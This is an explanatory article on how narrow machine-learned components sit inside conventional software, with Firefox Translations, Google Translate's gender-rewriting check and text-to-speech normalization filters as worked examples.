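# Narrow machine-learned components inside conventional software

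## What a learned component is and how much of a product it makes up

Many products that people call artificial intelligence, such as translation services, text-to-speech voices and document scanners, are conventional programs with one or a few trained models inside them. Programmers wrote most of the instructions by hand, as they would for any other software, and gave one or a few jobs to a learned component, which is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data.

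In a phone translation app, a traveller types a French sentence, taps a button and reads an English one. Hand-written code draws the text box, sends the text to a server, stores the history and checks whether the traveller has paid. The learned component only translates the French into English. Here, that component is a model, which consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that combines them with an input to compute an output. A training program set the weights by running the model on millions of French sentences, comparing each output with an existing English translation, and adjusting the weights slightly so that the next output would come closer.

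The surrounding code is the ordinary, human-readable software that prepares the model's input, handles its output and determines what happens next. The code and the model exchange data through an interface, an agreed form for the input and output. For the app, the input might be a string of text and two language codes, and the output a string of text. The interface specifies only the form of the data, so "The train leaves at nine" and "The train leaves at five" both satisfy it, whatever the French original was.

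The model is a black box, meaning that people can observe its inputs and outputs but cannot read the reasons for an output from its inner workings. An engineer with the file can print every weight and follow every multiplication, but no single weight stands for a rule such as "*gare* means station". When the app translates *neuf* as "five", there is no faulty line to find, whereas a patient programmer can usually find one in ordinary code.

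Models also differ in how many kinds of task they can do. A narrow model is trained for one kind, such as translating French into English. A general-purpose model, usually a large language model, can do many kinds on request, such as translating a text, summarising it or writing a reply. A task is bounded if it has a defined input, a defined kind of output, and limited time and resources. A developer can give a bounded task to either kind of model.

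### Why engineers accept a part they cannot read

For some jobs, nobody can write readable rules that work. The French word *avocat* means both "lawyer" and "avocado". A programmer could add a rule that picks "lawyer" when the sentence mentions a court and "avocado" when it mentions a salad, but the rule would fail on a sentence about a lawyer ordering a salad. Each fix needs more rules, and a language has thousands of such words, whose translation also depends on grammar and idiom. Natural speech is at least as hard. By 2017 WaveNet, a speech model from Google's laboratory DeepMind, could produce audio at up to 24,000 samples a second, according to Clark (2017), in *Google shrinks language translation code from 500,000 to 500 lines with AI*. Each sample is a number, and no one knows how to write instructions that choose so many numbers so that the result sounds like a person talking.

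Researchers did try to write the rules. In *A Golden Decade of Deep Learning* (2022), Jeff Dean recalls that systems built on logical rules about the world proved ineffective. He says the Cyc project, whose staff entered millions of pieces of human knowledge by hand, took a great deal of labour and made little progress towards machines that learn. Dean led Google Brain, Google's neural-network research team, so he is not a neutral source, but the company's products support his account. According to The New York Times' *The Great A.I. Awakening* (2016), speech recognition did not work very well until Google Brain took it on; afterwards, it transcribed speech on Android phones almost as well as humans.

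*Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, a 2015 paper by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, states that machine learning is required in exactly those cases where software logic cannot effectively express the desired behaviour without depending on external data. Writers at the technical publisher O'Reilly contrast billing with the board game Go. Billing follows a few business rules, so a programmer can write the program directly, and it is hard to imagine collecting the data to train one. An explicit program that plays Go well is very hard to write, but records of games are plentiful.

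*Deep Learning is Eating Software* (Warden, 2017) describes the developer becoming a teacher, who collects example inputs with the outputs they should produce and then studies the results. This work takes deep knowledge of the subject and less traditional programming skill. It also takes a lot of data. Payments, accounts and screen layouts have mostly stayed in ordinary code, partly because of that need for data and partly because someone can write down their rules.

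### How much of the code is machine learning

Sculley and colleagues are also the source of a much-repeated figure for the size of the learned part. They were writing about technical debt, the programmer's term for work that a quick solution leaves for later. They saw much of this debt in glue code, which moves data into and out of a ready-made machine-learning package, and suggested that a mature system might end up as at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue. They used the figure to argue that when the package makes up so little of the system, a team may do better to write its own than to adapt everything else to a ready-made one. They offered no count to support the figure, so it is best read as a rule of thumb from people who ran such systems.

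A small share of the code can still cause wide disruption. Sculley and colleagues named this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". In well-organised conventional software, an engineer can rewrite one function without changing the others, provided the function still behaves as its interface specifies. The parts of a learned component cannot be isolated in this way. If the typical values of one input shift, the importance of all the other inputs may shift too. Adding or removing an input, or altering a training setting, can have the same effect. A model that has adapted to a slightly wrong input signal may even perform worse when another team corrects the signal.

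In the translation app, the equivalent would be a clean-up step in the surrounding code that starts stripping accents, so that *pêcheur* (fisherman) and *pécheur* (sinner) both become *pecheur*. The component still takes in text and returns text, but translations change in sentences that nobody thought to check.

The slogan goes too far if taken literally, since retraining a model does not alter the code of the payment screen. A change affects the model and whatever uses its output. Sculley and colleagues worried especially about unrecorded users of that output, such as a program in another department that reads the model's predictions from a log. They advised teams to wrap black-box packages in a common interface, which makes a package easier to replace, although the effects on the output remain hard to predict.

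In *The Product Beyond the Model*, Nahar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) looked for complete products for end users, which were rare among the many research demos and course projects on GitHub, the main public host for source code. After narrowing 430,902 candidate repositories with automatic filters, they inspected about 4,000 by hand and kept 262. They then spent 10 to 15 hours on each of 30 products, including a document scanner, a video-conferencing system and an offline map. They chose half of the 30 for popularity, number of contributors or size, and drew the other half at random.

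The average product had 971,000 lines of ordinary code and 23,000 lines of machine-learning code, about 2.3% of the total. Elsewhere, the paper gives the mean size of the same 30 products as 564,000 lines, which is inconsistent with the first figure, although 23,000 lines would still be only about 4% of that. The products also ranged from 1,106 lines to more than 2.7 million, so a few very large ones dominate the mean.

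For safety, the amount of code around a model matters less than what that code does with the model's output. In 21 of the 30 products, it only passed on the raw prediction. Among the others, Subtitle Edit, an editor for video subtitles, runs extensive checks on text from its character-recognition and translation models. Seek, an app for identifying plants and animals, queries a second model online when the one on the phone has low confidence. Three other products discard predictions below a confidence threshold.

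Only five products acted on predictions automatically, including Honkling, which carries out moves in a game when it recognises a spoken command. Two asked the user to confirm an action, and the remaining 23 just displayed the prediction. Most of the sample therefore relied on users to catch wrong predictions, which works only where they can judge the output. A hiker can compare a leaf with a photograph of the species, but a traveller who reads no French cannot tell whether an English translation of it is right.

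Nahar and colleagues found tests of ordinary functions in 23 products and tests of the model in eight, and only one product monitored its model in use. In 12 of the 30 products, developers often changed machine-learning code and ordinary code together. In Honkling, for example, the speech-recognition script directly updates a button on the screen, so redesigning the button means editing the script. This problem differs from the one Sculley and colleagues described because it comes from a badly designed interface between the two kinds of code, which a programmer can fix.

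Nahar and colleagues ask readers to treat their work like a study with 30 interviews and to draw no statistical conclusions from it. They also found that open-source products resemble those of start-ups more than those of large technology companies. A company with a big engineering staff may check and monitor its models far more thoroughly than a start-up does.

*A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (Sens, Knopp and colleagues, 2024) was a larger survey and found much higher shares. It automatically measured 2,928 GitHub repositories. Each was written mainly in Python, depended on at least one of three popular machine-learning libraries, and had at least 5,000 lines of Python and 100 stars, GitHub's mark of popularity. The researchers removed copies and counted a function as machine-learning related if it used one of the libraries, created a model or formed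 part of a model's definition. Since much of the machine-learning code on GitHub exists to demonstrate or build models, they also sorted a random sample of 160 systems into groups by hand, placing some systems in more than one group.

| Systems | Machine-learning share of files | Machine-learning share of functions |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,928 | 42% | 34% |
| Demonstrations of a technique (67 in the sample) | 50% | 38% |
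| Tools for building models (60) | 35% | 29% |
| Systems serving a practical purpose (56) | 31% | 24% |

The last row is the closest match to a translation app, but not a close one, because about half of those 56 systems were libraries for other programmers. The function counts are lower bounds because the search misses functions that call a model through an intermediate function.

One survey arrives at 2% and the other at 24% or 31% partly because they use different units. For example, an app might have three files of 100 lines each that deal with the model, and seven files of 1,400 lines each that deal with screens, accounts and payments. Machine learning would then account for 30% of the files but about 3% of the lines.

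The rest comes from the choice of systems. Nahar and colleagues deliberately included very large products, and in 13 of their 30 the model was an optional extra. Sens and colleagues admitted only systems built on a machine-learning library, which would have excluded a product that sends its data to another company's model over the network and needs no such library itself. Their systems averaged 34,000 lines, with a median of 12,000. The method parsed Python, so the function count would probably have missed an interface written in JavaScript. Neither survey gives a figure for a commercial translation service, whose code outsiders cannot inspect. Both support the weaker claim that most of the code in a working product is ordinary code.

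### Why share of code is not share of behaviour

Counts of lines, files and functions measure how much code there is to read, but not how much of the product's behaviour depends on the learned component. The two can move in opposite directions. In Google Translate, the best-known example, some 500 lines of code reportedly replaced 500,000.

The original statement comes from a talk Jeff Dean gave to a group of start-ups in the summer of 2017 (Y Combinator, *Jeff Dean’s Lecture for YC AI*, posted 7 August 2017). In *Jeff Dean on building intelligent systems with large scale deep learning*, Dean describes the old translation system as using several large statistical models. One held the frequency of every five-word sequence in English. Another matched the words of French sentences to the words of English ones, and a phrase table and dictionary listed plausible equivalents. About 500,000 lines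 of code, much of it hand-written logic, connected these parts. The neural network that replaced the system took 500 lines in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and human judges rated its translations substantially higher for nearly every pair of languages.

The old system's tables came from data rather than hand-written translation rules, so it already contained learned components in the sense used here. But a person could read the tables, and an engineer who found a bad phrase could look up the entry and correct it. Google's slides for the translation workshop IWSLT (2017) describe the old design as many individual pieces, each tuned more or less independently, and the new one as a single network trained from end to end. The network's weights replaced the separate tables and the logic between them.

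The 500 lines define the network and how to train it, but they contain no French. The connection between *gare* and "station" is stored in the network's learned weights, which no line count includes. The count also leaves out TensorFlow. Clark, who reported the figures in a newsletter that October, added that the short program probably relied on Google's supporting infrastructure, which runs to billions of lines. Dean gave round numbers in a talk and did not explain how the lines were counted, but his figures are good enough for the order-of-magnitude comparison made here.

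Suppose that the rest of the app, including its screens, accounts and network connections, came to 100,000 lines. Translation would then have made up 83% of the code before the change and 0.5% afterwards. Over the same period, the neural network went from doing none of the translating to doing all of it. When it launched for Chinese to English in September 2016, the mobile and web apps used it for all machine translations in that direction, about 18 million a day, according to Google Research's *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*. The translation part's share of the code was therefore a poor measure of its importance.

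A better measure is how much of the product would remain without the model, and Nahar and colleagues sorted their 30 products in roughly this way. In 11, the model was the core. Text Fairy, which turns photographs of documents into text, would have no purpose without character recognition. In six, the model was significant but the product might survive without it, as Subtitle Edit would if people typed the subtitles by hand. In the other 13, the model was optional, like the recognition of facial expressions in the video-conferencing app Jitsi Meet. Products with a model at the core tended to have less code, averaging 112,000 lines compared with 754,000 for those with an optional one.

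Warden argued that one model is easier to improve than a stack of interlocking modules, and that replacing code with models sacrifices little debugging ability or control because many large systems are already too big for any one person to understand. No one can understand all of 500,000 lines at once, but a team can divide them up, trace a wrong output to the lines or table entries that produced it, and change those. To correct a network, engineers retrain it on new data, and if Sculley and colleagues are right, retraining can also alter translations that were correct before. The surrounding code is the part engineers can still read line by line and correct without retraining anything.

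## How a translation request travels through the software

Commercial translation services keep their code private, but Mozilla publishes the code and trained models behind the translation feature in its Firefox browser. Firefox translates on the user's device, so none of the process is hidden on a remote server. The feature grew out of Bergamot, a European Union research project involving Mozilla and four universities, according to Mozilla's *Training efficient neural network models for Firefox Translations* (2022).

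Suppose an English reader opens a French museum's web page that contains the sentence *Le musée est à 350 mètres de la gare centrale*, with the words *gare centrale* linked to a map. A correct translation would be "The museum is 350 metres from the central station", with the link on "central station". The table shows how the sentence moves through Firefox (the count of 12 tokens is illustrative).

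| Step | What does the work | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the language | A learned detector, then written rules | "French", and whether the detector is confident |
| Clean the text and set the link aside | Written code | The bare sentence, and a record of which words the link covered |
| Split the text into sentences | Written rules | One sentence |
| Cut the sentence into tokens | A written procedure using a vocabulary learned from data | 12 whole numbers |
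| Run the model | The learned model | A score for each possible next piece of English |
| Choose the output | Written code | A string of English |
| Restore the link | Written code, using word matches from the model | The English sentence with its link |
| Display | Written code | The changed page |

### From the page to the model

A web page can declare its language in a tag, but authors often get the tag wrong, according to a comment in Mozilla's source code. Firefox therefore also runs CLD2, a small trained detector that guesses the language from the text. According to Mozilla's *Contributing to Translations*, the developers tried another detector, fastText, but dropped it because it performed poorly in the browser. CLD2 had the advantage of already being part of Firefox.

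Written rules determine what Firefox does with the guess. In the code of September 2025, Firefox opens its translation panel if the tag and the detector agree, even when the detector has low confidence. If they disagree, it shows only a small button, however confident the detector is. On a page without a tag, it opens the panel only if the detector is confident. For most users, a wrong guess therefore causes an unwanted panel or a missing one, and they can correct the language in a menu before anything is translated. Users who have set Firefox to always translate a language don't get the chance to correct it first.

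Firefox has run the detector on every page load since version 154, released in August 2026, according to Releasebot's *Firefox Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a third-party copy of Mozilla's announcements. Mozilla's help page for users, *Firefox Translations*, says that on pages that mix languages, the feature focuses on the main language and may handle the rest badly.

The language codes then select a model. Each model translates in one direction between two languages, so French to English and English to French are separate files. Where no direct model exists, Firefox translates into English and then into the target language, as Mozilla's *Overview* describes. In August 2026, Mozilla's *Translate a webpage with Firefox* listed 51 languages, counting Chinese once although it has separate entries for two scripts. Version 155 added Marathi and Urdu, as Releasebot records, and Mozilla's notes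 for version 158 list Belarusian and Filipino, bringing the total to 55. If each of the other 54 languages has one model into English and one out of it, 108 models are enough for all 2,970 translation directions.

Translating from French to German through English loses distinctions that English does not express. French distinguishes *tu* from *vous* and German distinguishes *du* from *Sie*, but the first model translates both French words as "you", so the second model has to choose between the German words without that information.

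Before the text reaches the model, conventional code cleans it. Mozilla's engine code from September 2025 removes the spaces at either end, which can interfere with the translation, and puts them back afterwards. It also deletes soft hyphens, the invisible characters that mark where a browser may break a long word at the end of a line. If one were left inside *centrale*, the later steps would treat the word as a different string of characters.

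The Bergamot code then removes the link's tags and records which words they enclosed. The surrounding code keeps the link's web address and never passes it to the model.

Firefox splits the text into sentences with a general-purpose splitter built into the browser, which follows written rules about punctuation. Such rules can split text in the wrong place. For example, a rule that ends a sentence at every full stop followed by a capital would cut *M. Dupont* ("Mr Dupont") in two, and the model would have to translate each half separately. Mozilla's programmers found a similar fault with Chinese. When a quotation followed a full stop, the splitter attached the opening quotation mark to the sentence before it. They could not easily change the splitter, so they added one line of code, which anyone can check, to insert a space before the quotation mark and make the splitter break in the right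 place.

Next, a tool called SentencePiece cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed list. The tool compiles this list from character sequences that are frequent in the training text. The list usually has 32,000 entries, according to Mozilla's *Model Training Guide*. Common words such as *gare* probably have their own entries. The number 350 might be cut into "3" and "50", and neither piece represents a quantity that the model could check. The model usually copies the digits correctly because the translations in its training data did so. Pavlov (2025), a Mozilla engineer, lists numbers, web addresses and units of measurement in his slides for *Machine Translation and data at Mozilla* among the kinds of text that Mozilla trains its models to handle robustly. This training makes wrong numbers rarer but does not rule them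 out.

### Running the model and choosing the words

The model is a transformer, a type of neural network, run by a translation program called Marian. Its encoder turns the 12 French tokens into lists of numbers that represent each token in its context. Its decoder takes those lists and the English produced so far, and scores every entry in the English vocabulary on how well it would come next. After "The museum is", the entry for "350" or its first piece should score high and the entry for "banana" very low. The program adds one token to the output and runs the decoder again, repeating this until it adds the end-of-sentence marker.

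A network that did this well was at first far too large for a browser. Mozilla's engineers trained a large "teacher" model, had it translate a great deal of text, and trained a small "student" to reproduce the teacher's translations, a technique called distillation. They also stored each of the student's weights in one byte where the teacher used four. For English to Portuguese, the results in 2022 were:

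| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 192.75 million | 15.7 million |
| File size | 798 MB | 17 MB |
| Time to translate the test set on one processor core | 631 seconds | 17.9 seconds |
| BLEU score | 52.5 | 50.7 |

BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a human reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100. The student scored 1.8 points lower, with a file 47 times smaller. An average over a test set can hide worse translations of particular kinds of sentence, and these figures do not show whether the lost points came from clumsy phrasing or from wrong facts.

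The models have grown since. By August 2025 a typical one took up 20 to 35 MB, and its score on COMET, a quality measure that is itself a learned model, differed from Google Translate's by 1 to 5%, according to Pavlov. Mozilla now trains students in a "tiny" configuration and in larger ones that translate better. Mozilla still needs people to catch mistakes that the scores don't reflect. Neowin's *Firefox advances privacy for Chinese, Japanese, and Korean users* reports that "stuffed mushrooms" was translated as a plush toy during testing of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean models.

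Hand-written code chooses the output from the model's scores. Suppose that after "The museum" the model gives "is" a probability of 0.55 and "lies" 0.45. There are several plausible ways to continue after "is", so the most probable ending has a probability of only 0.4. After "lies", the most probable ending has a probability of 0.9. The two complete sentences then have probabilities of 0.55 × 0.4 = 0.22 and 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. A program that always takes the most probable next word picks "is" and misses the more probable sentence. Beam search avoids this by keeping several partial sentences at each step, and a beam of two would be enough here.

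Mozilla sets the beam to one in Firefox, so the software takes the most probable next word each time. This is the fastest option, and speed matters on a phone. Mozilla's training guide suggests a beam of four for a large model producing training text, where speed matters less. Either sentence in the museum example would serve the reader, and in general the most probable translation is not necessarily the most accurate.

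The same settings cap the output at twice the length of the input, so our 12-token input can produce at most 24 tokens. Translation models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase, and the cap ends the repetition. It has no effect on the incorrect translation "The museum is 530 metres from the central station", which is grammatical and the right length.

Small models also sometimes add words with no basis in the original, particularly when the input is short. Mozilla tests for this before release by measuring the share of tokens in a translation that correspond to nothing in the source sentence, then subtracting the same share for a human translation. The guide treats a difference of 0.001 as a possible cause for concern. Engineers can use this test to spot a problem with a model as a whole, but it doesn't show readers whether a particular sentence contains added words.

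### From the model back to the page

The word order changes when *gare centrale* becomes "central station", so the program cannot restore the link by counting words. Along with the translation, the engine returns an alignment, a table of how strongly each English token corresponds to each French one. If "central" matches *centrale* most strongly and "station" matches *gare*, the code puts the link tags around both English words, because the French words they match were inside the original link.

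The model produces the alignment, which can be wrong. The link might then cover only "station", or also include "the". It will still lead to the same map, because ordinary code keeps the address and doesn't send it through the model. If web addresses were sent through with the text, the software would depend on the model to copy every character correctly.

The engine code puts the saved spaces back and returns the text with an identification number, so the page can put it in the right place. If the engine reports an error, the code passes on an error message, but it does not judge the translation itself. Bergamot can also return quality scores, but Firefox's code does not request them. Like 21 of the 30 products that Nahar and colleagues examined, Firefox passes on the raw prediction. Its safeguard for the reader is a menu item that restores the original page.

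Most of Mozilla's tests for Firefox's translation feature replace the model with a stand-in that converts the text to capitals and adds the codes of the two languages at the end, according to Mozilla's guide for contributors. The rest of Firefox handles the result exactly as it would a real translation, so the stand-in works well for testing buttons and menus.

### What the model can reach

Firefox cannot distinguish good translations from bad ones, so Mozilla has limited what the translation component can access. This follows the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a program should have only the access its job requires. The translation component takes in text and returns text, so it doesn't need to open files, contact servers or read passwords.

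Firefox divides itself into processes, which the operating system keeps apart. The parent process has wide powers over the browser and downloads the models. A content process runs the museum's web page. The translation engine runs in a third process, of the same restricted kind that Firefox uses for web pages. This separation is partly for security and partly because models use a lot of memory, and Android may kill a process that uses too much. Mozilla's *Architecture* points out that losing the translation is better than losing the whole browser, and it requires Firefox to run such engines with minimum privileges.

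Mozilla compiles Marian to WebAssembly, a format for programs that run in a browser, which adds a further barrier inside that process. A WebAssembly program can read and write only its own block of memory and call only the outside functions that the surrounding code provides. Firefox initially sets aside about 234 MB for this block and copies the model files into it. The model is a table of numbers in that block, and the program that does arithmetic on it has no function for opening a network connection or a file.

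Mozilla also had to consider an attacker who has taken over the web page's process. The page and the engine exchange text over a direct channel, which would be a risk if any page could open one at any time. According to Mozilla's notes in a November 2025 copy of the code, the parent process has to start the first translation before the page's process can request further channels. A hijacked page can therefore request translations and do little else. The notes also say that the engine's own management code should be "as unprivileged as possible", but the work to remove its last special rights was unfinished. The isolation was therefore incomplete, although the remaining rights belonged to readable code and not to the model.

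The principle of least privilege also applies to the engine's memory and running time. Firefox sets the size of the engine's cache of past translations to zero, so the engine does not reuse one page's translation on another. The model's weights stay fixed until Mozilla ships a new file. A malicious page full of text that the model translates badly would therefore not affect later translations of the museum's page. To keep the browser responsive, the code pauses a long queue of translations about every tenth of a second to let other work run, and it drops the queue when the reader leaves the page.

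These limits matter most when the text is private. Firefox can translate a page behind a login, such as a bank statement, and the model then processes account numbers and balances. It cannot send them anywhere, whatever its weights contain. This assurance comes from the structure of the program and doesn't require interpreting the model. It covers secrecy and the safety of the device but not accuracy, so the translated statement may still show the wrong balance.

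### When the model file is the danger

The argument so far assumes that a model file contains only numbers. Some file formats can also hold code that runs when the software loads the model, which creates a risk before any translation begins.

Much machine-learning software is written in Python, whose standard format for saving objects is called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and one kind of instruction calls a named function with given arguments. Python needs this instruction to restore complicated objects, but an attacker can use it to make a file that runs an operating-system command. The attacker uploads the file to a model-sharing site as a French translation model, a developer downloads it, and the command runs as soon as the developer's program loads the file. The command has the program's rights, which may well include access to the network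 and the developer's documents. The file can also contain working weights, in which case the translations look normal and nobody becomes suspicious.

Safer formats, such as safetensors, developed by the model-sharing company Hugging Face, contain no instructions. A safetensors file begins with a plain list of the name, number type, dimensions and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights as raw numbers. A loader reads the list, checks that the sizes add up and copies the numbers into memory. The format cannot represent a function call. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, kept pickle, but since version 2.6, released in 2025, its loading function has by default accepted only a restricted set of object types.

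A data-only file can still be dangerous in two ways. A malformed file could exploit a programming error in the loader, which is one reason to load files inside a sandbox such as WebAssembly. Someone could also change the weights, for example by retraining the model to mistranslate the name of one medicine, and the altered file would still be valid. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the whole file, can be used to check whether a file differs from the one its publisher released, but not whether the publisher's version was bad.

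Firefox downloads a model, a vocabulary and, for some configurations, a list of likely word translations, all of which the engine reads as data. It also downloads the engine, which is executable code, because Mozilla leaves it out of the installer to save space. In *Consider how hash verification should work for language models and wasm binaries*, the developer gregtatum pointed out that Firefox keeps both the data files and the engine in the user's own folder, where other programs could tamper with them. Checking the hash each time would take time and a network request. Mozilla marked the issue as fixed in Firefox 113, but its code of September 2025 still skips the signature check when it loads files from disk.

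Omitting the check is easier to defend than it sounds, because a program that can write to the user's folder can usually do worse things than replace a translation model, and a replaced engine would still run inside WebAssembly in a restricted process. The omission still allows an attack that is harder to notice, in which someone swaps the weights so that the reader gets a false translation.

### Correcting a known weakness from outside the model

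Firefox shows whatever the model returns. Google Translate has gone further for one well-understood error.

Turkish uses the same pronoun, *o*, for "he" and "she". English has separate pronouns, and Google Translate's model selected one based on patterns in its training data. It translated *O bir doktor* as "He is a doctor" and made the equivalent sentence about a nurse feminine. The model contained no readable rule that Google's engineers could delete, so they built a workaround. *Providing Gender-Specific Translations in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2018) describes it in three stages.

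The system first detects whether a Turkish query leaves the gender open. A list of pronouns would not be enough, because Turkish often omits the pronoun. For example, *Biliyor mu?* can mean "Does he know?" or "Does she know?" Google therefore trained a separate classifier on thousands of human-labelled examples. If it classifies the query as neutral, the surrounding code sends the query to the translation model three times, with a marker for a feminine translation, with a marker for a masculine one, and with no marker. The model produced the requested gender 99% of the time.

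The final stage compares the results. The system displays both versions only if the one meant to be feminine is feminine, the one meant to be masculine is masculine, and the two differ only in gender. If one has "really" where the other has "actually", for example, the system discards the pair and shows the ordinary single translation.

Because the check was so strict, many ambiguous queries still got only one translation. Johnson estimated that about 10% of Turkish queries were ambiguous and that the system offered both genders for around 60% of those. Out of 1,000 queries, then, about 100 needed two translations, and about 40 of those got only one. The model could follow the instruction almost every time, but two separate runs often differed in some irrelevant word, and the check then rejected a good pair.

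*A Scalable Approach to Reducing Gender Bias in Google Translate* (Johnson, 2020) describes how Google's engineers solved this by changing the order of the steps. The new system translates once. If a gender-neutral source produces a gendered English sentence, a second, much smaller model rewrites that sentence in the other gender, and, as before, a check confirms that only the gender has changed. Because the rewriter starts from the finished sentence, it is unlikely to replace "really" with "actually". The rewriter also works only on English, so Google no longer needed a new classifier for each source language, and the company extended the feature to Finnish, Hungarian and Persian.

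To train the rewriter, the engineers used a program to swap the gender of pronouns in English sentences. "Her" becomes "him" in "I saw her" but "his" in "I saw her car", so the program generated both candidates and a language model picked the more natural one. The finished rewriter gave the requested gender 99% of the time.

Johnson measured the overall effect as bias reduction. Bias here is the share of translations that choose a gender the source left open, and the reduction is

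(old bias − new bias) ÷ old bias.

A fall from 90% to 45% is a relative reduction of 50%. For Turkish, the earlier system achieved a reduction of 60% and the rewriting system 95%. The rewriting system achieved at least 90% for Finnish, Hungarian and Persian. If the original model had chosen a gender in 90% of ambiguous Turkish sentences, the earlier system would have cut that share to 36% and the rewriting system to 4.5%. When the rewriting system displayed two versions, it was right to do so 97% of the time.

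Google took these measurements itself, and Johnson does not describe the test sentences, so the figures may not hold for the messier text people type into Google Translate. They also predate the service's move to the general-purpose model Gemini in late 2025.

Regardless of the percentages, when the detector misses a sentence or the check rejects a pair, the user gets the same single translation as before, with the old bias and no new error. The damage comes when the check passes a pair it should have rejected. The system handles only one error, which people had already noticed and could define precisely enough to test for. If the model changed 350 metres to 530, the system would not catch it, since both versions could contain the same wrong number and differ only in "he" and "she".

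## Text-to-speech: limiting a model's output with written rules

Google Translate's gender check runs after the model has finished a translation. In text-to-speech, written rules can block wrong words while the model is still producing its output. This works because a programmer can list in advance every acceptable reading of an expression such as "2 kg".

A text-to-speech system turns written text into audio. Most mature commercial systems do this in a series of steps, according to *The landscape of AI speech generation and deepfake detection* (King, 2026). Suppose an app has to read out "The Polish parcel weighs 2 kg".

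| Stage | What it does here | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Text normalization | Turns "2 kg" into "two kilograms" | A wrong word or number |
| Pronunciation | Turns words into speech sounds, and distinguishes "Polish" from "polish" | Badly mispronounced names, such as "Buccleuch" |
| Sound generation: acoustic model | Predicts the pitch, timing and tone of the speech | Slurred words, or an accent that drifts within a sentence |
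| Sound generation: waveform generator | Turns that prediction into audio samples | Faint distortion throughout |

Developers can use a different method for each stage. King recommends simple written rules for expressions like "£1.99", whereas training the acoustic model requires a large collection of transcribed recordings. Learned components suit sound generation because there are many good ways to speak a sentence, and a slightly odd intonation rarely misleads anyone.

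*Benchmarking Large Language Models for Grapheme-to-Phoneme Conversion* (2026) found that language models occasionally misread common Japanese words. Claude Opus, for instance, read the word for "real name" as *honme* instead of *honmyō*. A listener can often guess the intended word from the rest of the sentence, but may not notice if the normalization stage turns "2 kg" into "two grams", because the sentence still sounds normal.

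### How a model can score 99.7% and still be unsafe to use

Normalization seems well suited to a learned model because the right reading depends on context. In American English, 123 is "one hundred twenty three" in "123 pages" but "one twenty three" in the address "123 King Ave". Writing rules for all such cases takes specialists a lot of work. A network could learn from examples, but examples are scarce. People translate books for readers, which gives translation models examples to learn from, but no English reader needs "6ft" written out as "six feet".

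Sproat and Jaitly (2016), in *RNN Approaches to Text Normalization*, solved this problem by using Kestrel, Google's existing normalization system, to generate training data. They ran 1.1 billion words of English Wikipedia and 290 million words of Russian through Kestrel, which consists mostly of hand-written rules, and recorded its output. A manual check of about 1,000 examples suggested error rates of about 0.1% for English and 2.1% for Russian.

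They then trained networks to reproduce Kestrel's readings and tested them on about 92,000 English tokens from text not used in training. A token here is a word, a punctuation mark or a whole expression such as a date, not a piece of a word as in Firefox. The more accurate of their two designs received the characters of one token, with three words of context on either side, and produced the spoken words one at a time. It used attention, which gives more weight to the parts of the input that matter most for the next word.

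This attention model got 99.7% of the English tokens right, but it read "2 mA", meaning two milliamperes, as "two million liters" and changed a date from November to October. In Russian, it changed 750 volts to 750 hectares and 16 gigabytes to 16 hertz.

| Kind of token | Number in the English test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary words | 68,029 | 99.8% |
| Punctuation | 17,726 | 100% |
| Dates | 2,808 | 99.9% |
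| Whole numbers | 1,067 | 98.9% |
| Measures | 142 | 98.6% |
| Money | 36 | 97.2% |
| Times | 8 | 75% |

The overall score barely reflects these errors because 93% of the test consists of ordinary words and punctuation, for which the correct output is the same word or a pause. A program that did nothing else would score about 93%. If the model had misread all 142 measures, its overall score would have fallen by only about 0.15 percentage points.

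Two wrong measures in 142 might be acceptable if the mistakes were mild. In *Neural Models of Text Normalization for Speech Applications*, Zhang, Sproat and colleagues (2019) illustrate the difference between mild and serious mistakes with a road that is "45 km long". "Forty five kilometer long" is ungrammatical but understandable. "Thirty five kilometers long" is an unrecoverable error, meaning that a listener cannot tell what the original said. Someone who can see the text may notice the mistake, but a driver or a blind user has only the audio.

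Sproat and Jaitly suspect that these errors come from a usually useful property of neural networks, which learn to group words that appear in similar contexts. Litres, volts and hectares all follow numbers, so a network treats them as similar and sometimes substitutes one for another. Kestrel's rules would not make such a swap, so the network did not learn this error from Kestrel.

The attention model was also less accurate on tokens it had not seen in training. About 99.5% of the English test tokens had appeared in the training data, and the model got 99.8% of those right. It got 90.6% of the unseen tokens right, so it had learned to generalise, but much less reliably than its overall accuracy suggests.

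### Working through "2 kg"

Sproat and Jaitly add a filter made of written rules. It is an early example of a covering grammar, a set of rules that lists every acceptable output for an input without choosing among them. Such a grammar is much easier to write than a full system like Kestrel, which has to pick the right reading for each context.

The grammar covered only measures and money. Half of its roughly 150 lines moved currency symbols to match spoken order, turning "£5" into "5£". It also used a list of about 450 money and measure terms with their possible spoken forms, such as "kilogram" and "kilograms" for "kg". A separate component, learned from a few hundred examples, supplied number names such as "two".

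The software first matches "2 kg" against the rules, which permit two readings, "two kilogram" and "two kilograms". The first is ungrammatical but harmless, and permitting it saves the programmer from writing rules about singular and plural. The model then scores every word in its vocabulary as a possible first word. Only "two" begins a permitted reading, so the filter rules out every other word.

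The table shows the next step with invented probabilities. The model's cost is the negative natural logarithm of its probability, so more likely words have lower costs, and the software picks the option with the lowest total.

| Continuation after "two" | Model's probability | Model's cost | Cost from the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "kilometers" | 0.60 | 0.51 | infinite | infinite |
| "kilograms" | 0.30 | 1.20 | −1,000 | −998.80 |
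| "kilogram" | 0.05 | 3.00 | −1,000 | −997.00 |
| Stop here | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0 | 4.61 |

The filter makes the model choose "kilograms", where on its own it would have produced "two kilometers". The −1,000 is a reward for completing a permitted reading. Without it, the model might stop after the beginning of a reading, such as "two", because the filter must accept beginnings as well. The unfiltered network made this kind of mistake when it read "£5" as "five".

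The filter leaves the model's weights unchanged, and using it doesn't require knowing why the model ranked "kilometers" first. Anyone who can read the list of units can check what the filter permits.

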